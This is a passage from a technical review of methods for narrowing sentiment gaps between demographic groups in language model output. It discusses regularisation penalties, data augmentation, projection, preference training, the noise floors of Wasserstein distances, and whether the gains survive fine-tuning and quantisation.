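For occupations in the news model, semantic similarity fell by 67% and 53% under the two penalties, while the distance fell by 50% and 45%. Lost relevance could explain the whole improvement. The same is true of names, where similarity fell by 48% and 34% and the distance by 38% and 34%. For countries, similarity fell by about 30% with either penalty, but the distance fell by 46% with embedding regularisation and 51% with sentiment regularisation. Some of that improvement probably came from a change in tone, though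 the similarity score is too crude to measure how much.

### Why perplexity barely changed

A model can almost ignore the word "sheriff" when predicting later tokens without much effect on its perplexity, because perplexity averages over every token in the test articles and few of those tokens depend on that word. Suppose that ignoring the occupation raises the next-token loss by 0.5 for five tokens in a 500-token article. The average loss rises by 0.005, which raises a perplexity of 18 to about 18.09. Huang and colleagues also measured perplexity on only the articles that contain a group word, but that measure still averages over every token in those articles.

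The perplexity test also gives the model context that it lacks when it generates text. To compute perplexity, the model predicts each word of a real article from the words before it. An article about a sheriff soon mentions deputies and the county, so the model can predict "arrest" from those words even if it ignores "sheriff". When the model continues a short prompt, it has only the prompt and its own text to go on. If it starts writing about something else, it has no article text to bring it back to the sheriff.

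The extra training on text that contains group words in step 3 may also have offset some of the loss. In some cases perplexity improved despite the penalty. For occupations in the news model, it fell from 17.9 to 17.7 with sentiment regularisation at $\lambda = 100$.

A similar penalty had an equally selective effect on BERT. In *FairLangProc*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) tested several methods of reducing bias, including one by Liu and colleagues that penalises the distance between a model's representations of paired words. They trained BERT on nine standard language tasks with and without this penalty. The penalty changed results by less than one point on seven of them. On a task that asks how similar two sentences are in meaning, the correlation with human ratings fell from 87.9 to 55.4, where 100 is perfect. Pulling representations together may have damaged the model's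 ability to tell meanings apart, though a single failed training run could also explain the drop.

### Comparing the penalties at equal fairness

Sentiment regularisation should preserve more relevance than embedding regularisation because it is meant to leave differences in subject matter unchanged. In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues concluded that sentiment regularisation performed slightly better in most settings.

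The news model's results give some support to this. For names, embedding and sentiment regularisation reached nearly the same individual fairness score, 0.0100 and 0.0106 respectively, but semantic similarity was 7.5% with embedding regularisation and 9.5% with sentiment regularisation. For countries, the two penalties gave similar results.

In the Wikipedia model, embedding regularisation did better than sentiment regularisation for two of the three attributes, countries and occupations. For countries, embedding regularisation at $\lambda = 1$ had an individual score of 0.0064 and a semantic similarity of 36.4%. Sentiment regularisation at $\lambda = 100$ was worse on both, at 0.0074 and 29.7%. The pattern was the same for occupations on the looser similarity test, where embedding regularisation had 0.0082 and 39.6% and sentiment regularisation had 0.0088 and 35.8%.

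For names in the Wikipedia model, the penalty that reduced the distance more also reduced semantic similarity more. Embedding regularisation at $\lambda = 10$ reduced the distance by 34% and semantic similarity from 33.1% to 22.5%. Sentiment regularisation at $\lambda = 100$ reduced the distance by only 18% but kept similarity at 29.9%.

One possible reason for the difference between the models is that sentiment regularisation depends on a classifier, which had far fewer labelled sentences to learn from for the Wikipedia model. But the tables give a single figure for each setting and do not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated, so the advantage of either penalty could disappear in another run.

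### The human ratings

Huang and colleagues also had people rate texts from the news model, before and after sentiment regularisation at $\lambda = 100$. They used one pair of occupations and one pair of countries, and drew 50 texts per prompt from each model. Two people labelled each text as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1). Agreement between raters was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.47).

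| Prompts | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you" | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| "Libya is" and "Iceland is" | 0.291 | 0.155 |

With only 50 texts per prompt, even a perfectly fair model would produce a sizeable distance. The formula for the noise floor also covers scores with only three values, because the variance behind it, which *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives as $F(t)(1-F(t))/n$, applies to any distribution. If the labels are equally common, $F$ is 1/3 below 0.5 and 2/3 above it, and the expected distance between two samples from the same distribution is

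$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{50}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}} \approx 0.075$$

If 60% of the texts are neutral and the rest divide evenly, the noise floor, or the distance that chance alone would produce, is about 0.064. The distance of 0.056 for designer and accountant is below that. This doesn't show that the gap is zero, because a real gap of 0.05 could easily give the same result. The distance of 0.155 for Libya and Iceland is about twice the noise floor, so a gap probably remained.

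The improvement is also clearer for occupations than for countries. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, each gap has a standard error of about 0.06, and the change in a gap has a standard error of about 0.085. The gap between designer and accountant fell by 0.277, more than three times the standard error of the change. The gap between Libya and Iceland fell by 0.136, which is only 1.6 times the standard error and could be chance.

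These ratings are useful because they don't depend on how an automatic classifier scores text about Libya or accountants. But they cover only two pairs of prompts, out of 450 for countries and 4,060 for occupations, and the starting distances for those pairs are more than ten times the averages measured with Google's classifier. Results for such unusual pairs may not hold for typical ones. The ratings also cover only sentiment regularisation.

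The less biased models did not write better text than the baseline in the samples that Huang and colleagues print for the occupation template. With sentiment regularisation, the prompt "You are a designer, and you" continues with "may hatch your old lake" and a recommendation to choose a lakeside resort. With embedding regularisation, it continues with "do ski for every variety set". The baseline's text, about a "smart young Twitter fan", isn't about design either, but it at least makes grammatical sense. A rater could reasonably label all three as neutral or mildly positive.

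To check the semantic similarity score, Huang and colleagues had people rate 100 texts as irrelevant, somewhat relevant or relevant. Agreement was again moderate (kappa 0.45). They report that their automatic measures correlate strongly with the human ratings, so the drop in similarity probably reflects a loss that readers would notice.

### How well the experiment was designed

The evaluation used templates that the models had not seen in training, but the same ten countries and 29 occupations. In step 3, the penalty had repeatedly compared these words with each other, such as Syria with Denmark or sheriff with designer. The results therefore show that the penalties can make a model treat those particular words more alike, but not whether the effect extends to other words, such as Nigeria or plumber. Training with half the words and testing with the other half would have checked this.

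A separate copy of the model was trained for each attribute, so it is also unclear whether training a model to treat occupations alike made it more or less fair about countries. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that reducing one bias may worsen another and that no comprehensive study had tested this.

Sentiment regularisation seems to have done more than fit the model to Google's classifier, which supplied the training labels. In the news model, regularisation at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ lowered the individual score for countries by 51% when measured with Google's classifier and by 55% when measured with the word count. The reductions were 45% and 48% for occupations, and 34% and 37% for names. If the model had merely exploited quirks of Google's classifier, the reductions measured with the word count should have been smaller.

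The extra training could also have lowered the distances by itself, since the penalised models were trained on more text containing group words than the baseline was. Huang and colleagues didn't give the baseline the same additional training, so a comparison with it can't rule this out. The effect of $\lambda$ is evidence against this explanation, because copies with different values of $\lambda$ had the same number of additional updates, yet the country score in the news model was 0.0158 at $\lambda = 100$ and 0.0102 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$.

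The distances may have fallen because the text became blander or more repetitive, which is harder to rule out. If a penalty moved every text's score halfway towards 0.5, all the distances would halve, but the groups would stay in the same order and the gaps between them would be just as large relative to the spread of scores. Comparing each model's spread of scores before and after training would help to separate this effect from a real reduction in bias.

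*Societal Biases in Language Generation* illustrates how the variety of generated text affects the scores. It applied Huang and colleagues' templates and both fairness scores to three small models, using several ways of choosing the next word. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, GPT-2 used 845 different words and had an individual score of 0.19. With nucleus sampling, it used 3,443 different words and scored 0.36. The other two models also had lower scores when their text was less varied. XLNet with beam search had the lowest individual score, 0.08, and wrote sentences such as "Raven is known for her work."

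This test exaggerates the effect because it used only one text per prompt. The distance between two prompts is then the difference between two scores. Two independent scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 differ by a third on average, even if the model is perfectly fair, so these results mostly measure how varied the sentiment is. With 1,000 texts per prompt, that noise largely averages out. Variety would still matter, though, because a narrower spread of scores also limits how large real gaps can be.

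### No known replication

No independent replication of the two penalties seems to have been published. Other researchers have used the measurements more than the training method. DeepMind's Gopher team reused the group fairness score, and *Societal Biases in Language Generation* reused the templates and both scores, but neither retrained a model with the penalties. FairLangProc tested a related penalty on BERT, but measured the model's performance on language tasks and its word associations, not the sentiment of generated text.

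Cost may be one reason. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* calls it "costly and impractical" to retrain models for every new bias researchers find, and notes that most methods that train from scratch have used small models. But a replication wouldn't have to start from scratch, because many capable models now have public weights and the penalties apply only in the last, relatively short stage of training. Repeating that stage several times from different random starting points, with some group words held back for testing, would show how stable the improvement is and whether it extends to words outside the training list.

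## Other ways to narrow sentiment gaps

Embedding and sentiment regularisation act on a model's hidden states at the group word. The model can still treat the groups differently in the words that follow, and it tends to retain less of the group word's meaning. Other methods change the training text, the outputs or the prompt. Few have been tested for their effect on the sentiment of generated text, so much of the evidence comes from classifiers or word associations.

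### Earlier methods

Counterfactual data augmentation, which Lu and colleagues described in 2018, adds a copy of each training sentence about one group, changed to be about another. For example, it adds "The accountant opened the oven" to go with "The baker opened the oven". The model learns from every word of both sentences, including the words after "baker" and "accountant" that the two penalties don't cover.

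In principle this removes the gap entirely. Suppose a corpus has $n_A$ passages about group A, which continue according to a distribution $p_A$, and $n_B$ passages about group B, which follow $p_B$. After full augmentation, both groups have the same passages, and the best prediction for either one is

$$q = \frac{n_A\, p_A + n_B\, p_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

Augmentation can reduce the Wasserstein distance to zero, but the model then describes accountants opening ovens as often as bakers. Like the penalties, it makes the text less relevant to the occupation. The mixture also mostly reflects the larger group. If 90% of the original passages are about men, the model learns to write about women mostly the way those passages describe men.

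Real models don't get that far. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on CrowS-Pairs, where the score is the percentage of pairs in which a model prefers the stereotyped sentence and 50% is ideal. With augmentation, Llama-2's score improved from 60.3% to 58.3% for gender but worsened from 67.6% to 71.4% for race. GPT-2's score for gender didn't change. A short round of training on swapped text probably can't outweigh everything a model has already learned.

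Garg and colleagues worked on outputs. They trained a toxicity classifier with a penalty on the difference between its output $g$ for a comment and for the swapped copy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \left| g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \right|$$

A low penalty here means a small gap, at least for the swaps in the training data, because the penalty and the fairness test use the same quantity. Garg and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the gap without harming the classifier's performance.

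A language model has no single output to match across groups, so Lan and colleagues match its probabilities for the next word. They use the model to generate the group words instead of writing a list by hand, then fine-tune it to reduce the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its predictions for prompts that differ only in the group mentioned. On stereotype tests, Llama-2's scores fell to 54.1% for gender and 55.6% for race, and BERT's score for race fell from 58.1% to 47.5%, slightly below the ideal. These tests don't measure sentiment directly, though, and longer continuations could still differ in tone even if the probabilities for the next word are equal.

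Projection removes group information from hidden states. A researcher trains a simple classifier to guess the group from a hidden state $h$, takes the direction $u$ (of length 1) that the classifier relies on, and subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict a demographic attribute from a model's representations and then removes the information the classifier used. The researcher repeats this with new classifiers until they guess no better than chance. Liang and colleagues adapted INLP to text generation in 2021 by applying it each time the model chooses a token, so it covers the whole continuation without changing the model's parameters. But like embedding regularisation, it can remove legitimate differences along with differences in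 tone. Its results are also erratic. In the comparison by Lan and colleagues, INLP lowered BERT's gender score from 58.0% to 51.2% but raised its race score from 58.1% to 68.0%.

In 2020, Sheng and colleagues changed only the prompt. They searched automatically for short strings of tokens that, when placed before prompts about two groups, would make the regard expressed in a model's text more equal. The generated text became more even between groups and less negative overall. This method avoids retraining and measures bias in the text the model writes. But the search needs access to the model's gradients, and it can also find strings that make the model write hostile text about a chosen group.

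### Wasserstein independence for text classifiers

Huang and colleagues had judged it too expensive to put a Wasserstein distance into the training loss for generated text. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*, did so for classifiers, and all their results concern the labels that classifiers assign. Their aim is to make a predicted label $\hat{Y}$ independent of the group $A$. If the two are independent, shuffling the labels among the texts leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so a natural measure of dependence is

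$$I_W(\hat{Y}, A) = W_1\big(p(\hat{Y}, A),\; p(\hat{Y})\,p(A)\big)$$

Suppose a classifier labels 70% of texts about men and 50% of texts about women as positive, with equal numbers of each. Positive texts about men make up 35% of the total, and shuffling would make that 30%. Turning the real distribution into the shuffled one requires changing the labels of 10% of all texts, which is half the 20-point gap between the groups. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the measure is always proportional to the demographic parity gaps, weighted by group size.

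Like the score of a sampled text, a final label has no useful derivative. The researchers therefore use hidden states from two small networks that both read BERT's representation of the text. One predicts the label and has the hidden state $z_y$. The other predicts the group and has the hidden state $z_a$; they train it first and then freeze it. The loss for the label network is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \beta\, W_1\big(p(z_y, z_a),\; p(z_y)\,p(z_a)\big)$$

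A third network, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance, because the sorting method used for single sentiment scores doesn't work for vectors. The critic learns to give higher values to real pairs, in which $z_y$ and $z_a$ come from the same text, than to shuffled pairs, in which they come from different texts. The distance is the largest difference in average value that any critic could achieve if its output can change no faster than its input. The label network then trains to predict well while making the two kinds of pair harder to tell apart.

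Leteno and colleagues tested this by having the classifier label tweets in Standard American English and African American English as positive or negative, and sort biographies of men and women into 28 occupations. The gap in the table summarises, in percentage points, how much the share of correctly recognised texts differs between the groups.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, with penalty |
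|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 72.3% | 75.2% | 38.8 | 8.6 |
| Biographies | 82.3% | 82.4% | 14.9 | 11.0 |

The tweet result is impressive, and it matters for measuring sentiment bias because a sentiment classifier that treats dialects more equally would score generated text more fairly. Accuracy may have risen because the classifier had been using dialect as a misleading shortcut. For biographies, the gain is modest and some rival methods did better. With hidden states from a newer model built on Mistral, Leteno and colleagues reduced the gap from 13.9 points to 10.0, while a rival method that also balanced the training data reduced it to 7.3 but lost about one point of accuracy.

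The method also needs no swapped sentences. A group network trained on Kiritchenko and Mohammad's template sentences correctly predicted the gender in the biographies 98.1% of the time, and the gap was almost the same, at 11.1 points. The method should therefore suit text such as dialect, where no single word marks the group and a token set is useless.

A newly trained classifier could still recover gender from the biographies' hidden states 96.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% after ordinary training and 97.6% after INLP. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 100 cut this to 77.7% in the 2025 experiments, but the model's accuracy fell by about a point and the gap grew slightly. Hiding the group better did not make the predictions fairer, which is a reason to doubt embedding regularisation's assumption that hidden states need to match.

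At $\beta = 0.1$, the gap on tweets was only 0.5 points, but this was because the model was performing at chance, with 50.4% accuracy. The rule for choosing the best version of the model had selected one from the start of training.

### Fine-tuning towards a chosen distribution

Making a model's outputs for two groups more similar doesn't determine what those outputs will be. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) choose a target distribution in advance. For each of 225 US professions, they measure how a model's preference divides between male and female words in a set of templates. They then fine-tune the model to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target, either an equal split or the real shares of men and women in that profession. The results concern word associations, not sentiment.

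With the equal target, measured bias fell by more than 98% in three BERT-type models, while their loss in predicting ordinary text rose by 2% to 15%. The test used professions and templates that were absent from training. Huang and colleagues did not run this check for their group words. An older method that equalises a model's attention to paired words removed about as much bias but raised the prediction loss more than tenfold. Standard language-understanding tests barely detected that damage, so they are a poor way to check for it.

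Two Llama 3 models were already close to an equal split by this measure, so Shrestha and Srinivasan trained them only towards the employment figures. The divergence fell by 54% and 57%, while perplexity rose by 1% to 6%. This reduced bias by the chosen definition, but it made the models associate professions with gender more strongly. The initial balance may also be partly an artefact of the measure. If it uses the average loss per token, an eight-token sentence that is 2.2 times as likely with "he" as with "she" would score as a split of about 52 to 48.

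Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, come closer to Huang and colleagues' problem, because they control the sentiment of generated text about 39 occupations. For every occupation, they aim for equal shares of positive, neutral and negative text. They train the model to begin each answer with a sentiment marker. One part of the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the markers' probabilities and the target, and the other trains the model to write text that fits its marker. To generate a text, the program samples a marker from the model's probabilities, and the model continues from there.

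The markers avoid the main difficulty with sampled text because training can adjust the mix of sentiments without sampling. The mix depends on the probabilities of a few tokens at one position, and those probabilities change smoothly with the model's parameters.

The table shows results for stories about a day in the life of someone in each occupation, with a language model judging the sentiment. The error is the average difference between a category's actual share and one third.

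| Model | Before | Told to aim for an even mix | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The error is highest, at 0.444, when every text has the same sentiment. If one category dominates, an error of 0.42 means that about 96% of the stories fall into it, and 0.13 means about 53%. Fine-tuning therefore had a large effect on the smaller Qwen model, but the larger one still wrote about four in five stories in the same tone. In shorter texts, fine-tuning slightly increased Llama 3.1 8B's error, from 0.159 to 0.199. Scores on general tests of ability fell by no more than 2.4 points.

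However, hitting a target is not the same as closing a gap. Two occupations whose stories are both 96% positive have almost no gap between them, although both are far from an even mix. With scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three categories, and errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ for two occupations,

$$W_1 \le 1.5\,(e_1 + e_2)$$

With an error of 0.13 each, the distance between occupations could still be as large as 0.39. Fine-tuning could also widen the gap if it moved some occupations further than others. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues report the distance to the target, not between occupations, so their results don't show whether the gap narrows or widens.

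It is also unclear why a third of all stories about nurses should be negative. Zheng and colleagues cite both of these fine-tuning studies for setting a target without explaining why models should be evaluated against it. A developer could avoid an arbitrary mix by using the model's own average over all occupations as the target, which would preserve the model's usual tone.

### Preference training

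Today's assistants get much of their tone from preference training. People or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer $y^+$ a higher score than the rejected one $y^-$, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. The assistant then trains to write answers that earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves.

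Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares only answers to the same prompt, so nothing in the procedure makes a model treat two groups alike. It also pushes the model toward the single best answer rather than a balanced mix. When Jiang, Keleg and colleagues used DPO with a target of equal numbers of men and women, the error reached its maximum of 0.500 in all four models, meaning that each occupation ended up with only one gender.

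Preference data may help explain why assistants sound positive. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that preferred answers were significantly more positive than rejected ones in two widely used datasets. But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that sentiment barely separated preferred from rejected answers in the data it examined. These findings are compatible because datasets differ, and a small difference can be statistically significant in a large dataset. Whatever its cause, a generally positive tone would narrow sentiment gaps, as it probably did on Bouchard's open-ended prompts.

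A model's output also depends on whose preferences it learns. In a controlled comparison across seven models, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) found that training on women's feedback produced slightly less toxic text than training on men's. Feedback from liberal and white participants produced slightly more emotionally aware text than feedback from conservative and Black participants. These shifts in a model's overall manner don't show whether it treats the groups it writes about more equally.

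*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* provides the most direct evidence on differences between groups. It found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in answer quality between prompts that mention different races or genders. This may be partly because the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person.

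The penalty on the gap between the two prompts' average rewards is meant to counter this. To keep the reward model's own bias out of the comparison, a program rewrites the answers to the male prompt to refer to a woman and scores both sets under the female prompt, then does the same in reverse. The penalty reduced the differences while preserving quality. Unlike both of Huang and colleagues' penalties, it acts on whole generated answers. A trainer could replace the rewards with sentiment scores, but equal averages wouldn't guarantee equal distributions.

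Preference training may also affect open bias more than hidden bias. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with three preference methods, then tested which personality traits it associated with speakers of African American English and Standard American English. None of the methods changed these associations much, but the associations shifted more when the prompt named a race. Teaching the model to follow instructions first also made its biases harder to change. The study tested traits rather than sentiment, but the difference between the dialect and named-race results suggests that a model could improve on templates that name a group while reacting to dialect much as before.

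None of these experiments compared groups' sentiment distributions before and after preference training. The comparison would be easy because Meta and Alibaba publish both the base and instruction-tuned versions of many Llama and Qwen models. A researcher could give both versions the same templates and report each group's average sentiment along with the distances between groups, to distinguish fairer treatment from a general rise in positive sentiment.

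### Instructions and personas

A company that builds on an assistant can add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and sets the assistant's role and tone. System prompts are the successor to Sheng and colleagues' trigger phrases. They are written in ordinary language and require no access to the model's parameters.

Instructions have had mixed results. The request for an even mix of sentiments helped with stories, but in shorter texts it raised Qwen2.5 7B's error from 0.405 to the maximum of 0.444. The model writes each text without access to the others, so it can't balance them. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) avoided that problem by asking for 20 user profiles at once and instructing the model to make them diverse in gender, age, ethnicity and other respects, but bias did not improve significantly on any dimension. That test concerns which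 people a model invents, though, and an instruction to write equally warmly about everyone might work better.

*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) measured sentiment gaps directly and concluded that giving a model a persona redistributes bias rather than reducing it. It used BOLD, a public collection of text openings about different groups. With no persona, the gender gap was 0.170 for GPT-4o mini (95% interval 0.041 to 0.300) and 0.064 for Llama 3.1 8B (0.003 to 0.217). Intervals this wide make it hard to tell a real improvement from noise. BOLD's openings also differ between groups in more than one word, so the gaps partly reflect subject matter.

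### The methods compared

The table lists what researchers have measured for each method and the kind of system they measured it on. "Stereotype score" is the CrowS-Pairs percentage, for which 50% is ideal.

| Method | Access needed | Target | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Training text, parameters | Same text about every group | Word probabilities: Llama-2 stereotype score 60.3% to 58.3% for gender, 67.6% to 71.4% for race | Extra training, some false sentences |
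| Output matching | Parameters, swapped texts | Same output for a text and its copy | Toxicity classifier: smaller gap | No harm to performance reported |
| Next-word matching | Parameters | Same next-word probabilities | Word probabilities: Llama-2 stereotype score 60.3% to 54.1% for gender, 67.6% to 55.6% for race | Fine-tuning |
| Projection | Hidden states | No group information | Word probabilities: BERT stereotype score 58.0% to 51.2% for gender, 58.1% to 68.0% for race | Can remove useful information |
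| Trigger phrases | Gradients for the search, then only the prompt | Equal regard | Generated text: more equal and less negative regard | A new search for each model |
| Wasserstein independence | Classifier's parameters, a group predictor | Labels independent of group | Classifiers: gap 38.8 to 8.6 points for tweets, 14.9 to 11.0 for biographies | Lower accuracy if the penalty is strong |
| Fine-tuning to a gender split | Parameters | Equal or real shares per profession | Word probabilities: divergence from real shares down 54% to 57% in Llama 3 | Perplexity up 1% to 6% |
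| Fine-tuning with sentiment markers | Parameters, vocabulary | Equal thirds of each sentiment | Generated stories: error from 0.30–0.42 to 0.13–0.32 | Up to 2.4 points on general tests |
| Ordinary preference training | Parameters, preference data | Highest-rated answer | Generated text: wider quality differences between groups | Large training run |
| Reward matching | Parameters, reward model, paired prompts | Equal average reward | Generated text: smaller differences between groups | Several sampled answers per prompt |
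| Instructions | Prompt only | Whatever the instruction requests | Generated text: no significant gain for invented profiles, mixed results for sentiment | Almost none |

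## Whether lower scores carry over to real use

For a lower fairness score on templates to help people, the improvement has to hold on the prompts that people actually write, survive later training and compression, and change what a finished application produces. The changed text then has to leave someone better off. Researchers have evidence on every step except the last, but most of it concerns other kinds of bias, such as classifiers that make more mistakes about some groups than others, rather than the sentiment of generated text.

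### Other prompts

Bouchard concludes from tests of five OpenAI and Google models that bias varies more between sets of prompts than between models. The clearest example is toxicity, which appeared in 18.1% of GPT-4o's continuations of provocative phrases but in almost none of its dialogue summaries. A company that tested GPT-4o only on those phrases would greatly overestimate the risk in a summarising tool. Testing it only on mild phrases could lead the company to underestimate the risk of stereotypes, which a classifier flagged in 2.9% of GPT-4o's continuations of such phrases and 8.9% of its summaries.

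The conclusion is weaker for sentiment. A model's best and worst sentiment distances across the five sets of prompts differ by 0.047 on average, only slightly more than the average difference of 0.040 between the best and worst models on the same set. Both averages depend heavily on GPT-4o mini's one high score on the stereotype prompts.

The rankings are more worrying for anyone choosing a model, because they give no evidence that the template score helps to find the best model for another task. GPT-4o had the lowest sentiment distance of the five models on the open-ended templates, which resemble those of Huang and colleagues, but came fourth or fifth on each of the other four sets of prompts. The template ranking has a rank correlation of 0.1 with the ranking on summaries, and between −0.5 and −0.8 with the other three. Many of the distances differ by only a few thousandths, so some of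 the places may be due to chance, and five models are too few to establish a negative relationship.

Bouchard presents this as a comparison between benchmarks and deployment, but all the prompts come from academic datasets. The dialogues, for instance, come from a public research collection rather than a company's conversations with its customers. Bouchard expects real use to vary even more, because users have different aims and some use specialist language. This seems likely, but the experiments don't test it. They also stop after one response, whereas chatbot conversations often continue for many turns.

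These results compare different models, so they don't show whether an improvement in one model carries over to other prompts. A penalty could halve the sentiment distance on every set of prompts even if each set ranked the models differently. Huang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this happens because they tested the penalised models on only ten templates per attribute.

The result can also depend on the kind of test. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models for gender and nationality bias using three methods: the BBQ question-answering test, a language model that judged answers to about 350 loaded questions per category, and a sentiment test modelled on Huang and colleagues' method. Their sentiment test used the largest Wasserstein distance between any two groups instead of an average.

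For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B ranked last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on sentiment. For gender, Flan-T5-XL ranked first with the judge and last on sentiment.

Some of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as bias. In one BBQ question, the narrator invites a British friend and an Iranian friend to an event and wishes that only the Iranian had come, because the other was rude. Llama's answer was that it couldn't be determined who was a rude guest. BBQ marks this as wrong, although it is hardly evidence of prejudice. Some of the judge's scores were also odd. On the question of why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5-XL's answer, "They are competitive", got 7 out of 10, where 10 is unbiased, while a Llama model's longer answer about historical and social factors got 5. The judge was Llama 3.1 70B, which was also one of the five models in the ranking.

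Noise may explain much of the sentiment ranking for nationality. Berrayana and colleagues used 31 nationalities and about 300 prompts, so each nationality had only about ten texts if each prompt produced one. If scores are evenly spread, two samples of ten from the same distribution are about 0.14 apart on average. The largest of the 465 distances between pairs of nationalities would be much higher, even for a fair model. The gender ranking is more reliable, since about 150 texts per gender would reduce the average distance due to noise to about 0.04.

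A model may answer BBQ questions correctly and still write more warmly about one group than another, so the disagreement between the tests doesn't show which one is right. A company needs to know which behavior matters in its application before it picks a test.

### Further training

A company that builds on a language model often trains it further on its own text, which could undo an earlier reduction in bias. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, using classifiers built on RoBERTa. They trained the model on one task while reducing bias, then trained it on another task without trying to reduce bias further.

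In two of the experiments, both tasks were to detect hate speech in posts from the social network Gab and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. To reduce bias, Jin and colleagues penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim" to identify hate speech. They then measured how often each classifier wrongly flagged harmless template sentences about 25 groups. Each score below is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's false-alarm rate and the overall rate, so lower is fairer.

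| Training | Gab classifier | Stormfront classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other task first, no bias reduction | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other task first, with bias reduction | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final task only, with bias reduction | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Training the model on the other task first, with bias reduction, improved the scores. But extra training without bias reduction produced 77% of that improvement for Gab and 70% for Stormfront, and the remaining difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Reducing bias during the final task worked far better.

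The benefit lasted better when both stages used posts from the same collection. When a model trained on half of the Gab posts and then on the other half, bias reduction in the first stage lowered the final score from 17.7 to 10.0. The benefit lasted less well when the tasks were very different, as when a model trained on biographies and then learned to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Bias reduction in the first stage narrowed the gap between its performance on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 10.5 points to 9.3. A model that skipped the biographies had a gap of 8.0, so training on them widened the gap by more than bias reduction narrowed it.

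Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They also used RoBERTa, but reduced bias by removing a direction from its word embeddings before training it to identify people's occupations from their biographies. The trained model was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the biography used "he" instead of "she". Even when they removed the direction at 50 times the usual strength, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original.

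In one experiment, they first measured something close to sentiment bias. They had RoBERTa complete short sentences about people from different groups, took the 20 most likely words for each, and measured how negative the words were. They then trained the model to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. An increase of 0.1 (one standard deviation) in average negative sentiment towards a group was associated with a 3.7% rise in false alarms about that group. A 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic comments about the group in the new training data was associated with a 6.3% rise.

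This is some evidence that a model's sentiment towards a group affects its later behaviour, but the effect is modest and concerns a classifier's mistakes. The figures are also correlations, so other differences in how people write about each group could explain them.

Steed and colleagues consider their findings compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, because both suggest that later training can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier. Their results may differ because Jin and colleagues changed the whole model while it learned a task, often one related to the final task, whereas Steed and colleagues edited only the embeddings. Huang and colleagues' penalties also change the whole model through training, which may help the reduction in bias last. But that training uses general text, which may have little in common with the data a company later trains on.

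Balancing a company's own data may not solve the problem. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the pattern of bias barely changed. For a text generator, it is safest to measure the sentiment distance again after the last round of training and to apply any penalty at that stage.

### Compression

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested three quantisation methods on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They measured sentiment by having each model continue openings from the BOLD collection and classifying the continuations with VADER.

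Storing each of the models' numbers in 8 bits changed their average sentiment by less than 2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Stronger compression affected some models more. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1 8B's average fell from 74.3 to 66.0, while Qwen2.5 14B's fell by only half a point. Most gaps between groups changed little, though sentiment rose for some religions and fell for others.

These findings suggest that mild compression is unlikely to create a large sentiment gap. They are weaker evidence on whether compression would bring back a gap that training had reduced, because Marcuzzi and colleagues didn't test models trained to be less biased. They also generated text by always taking the most likely next word, so each prompt produced a single text rather than a distribution.

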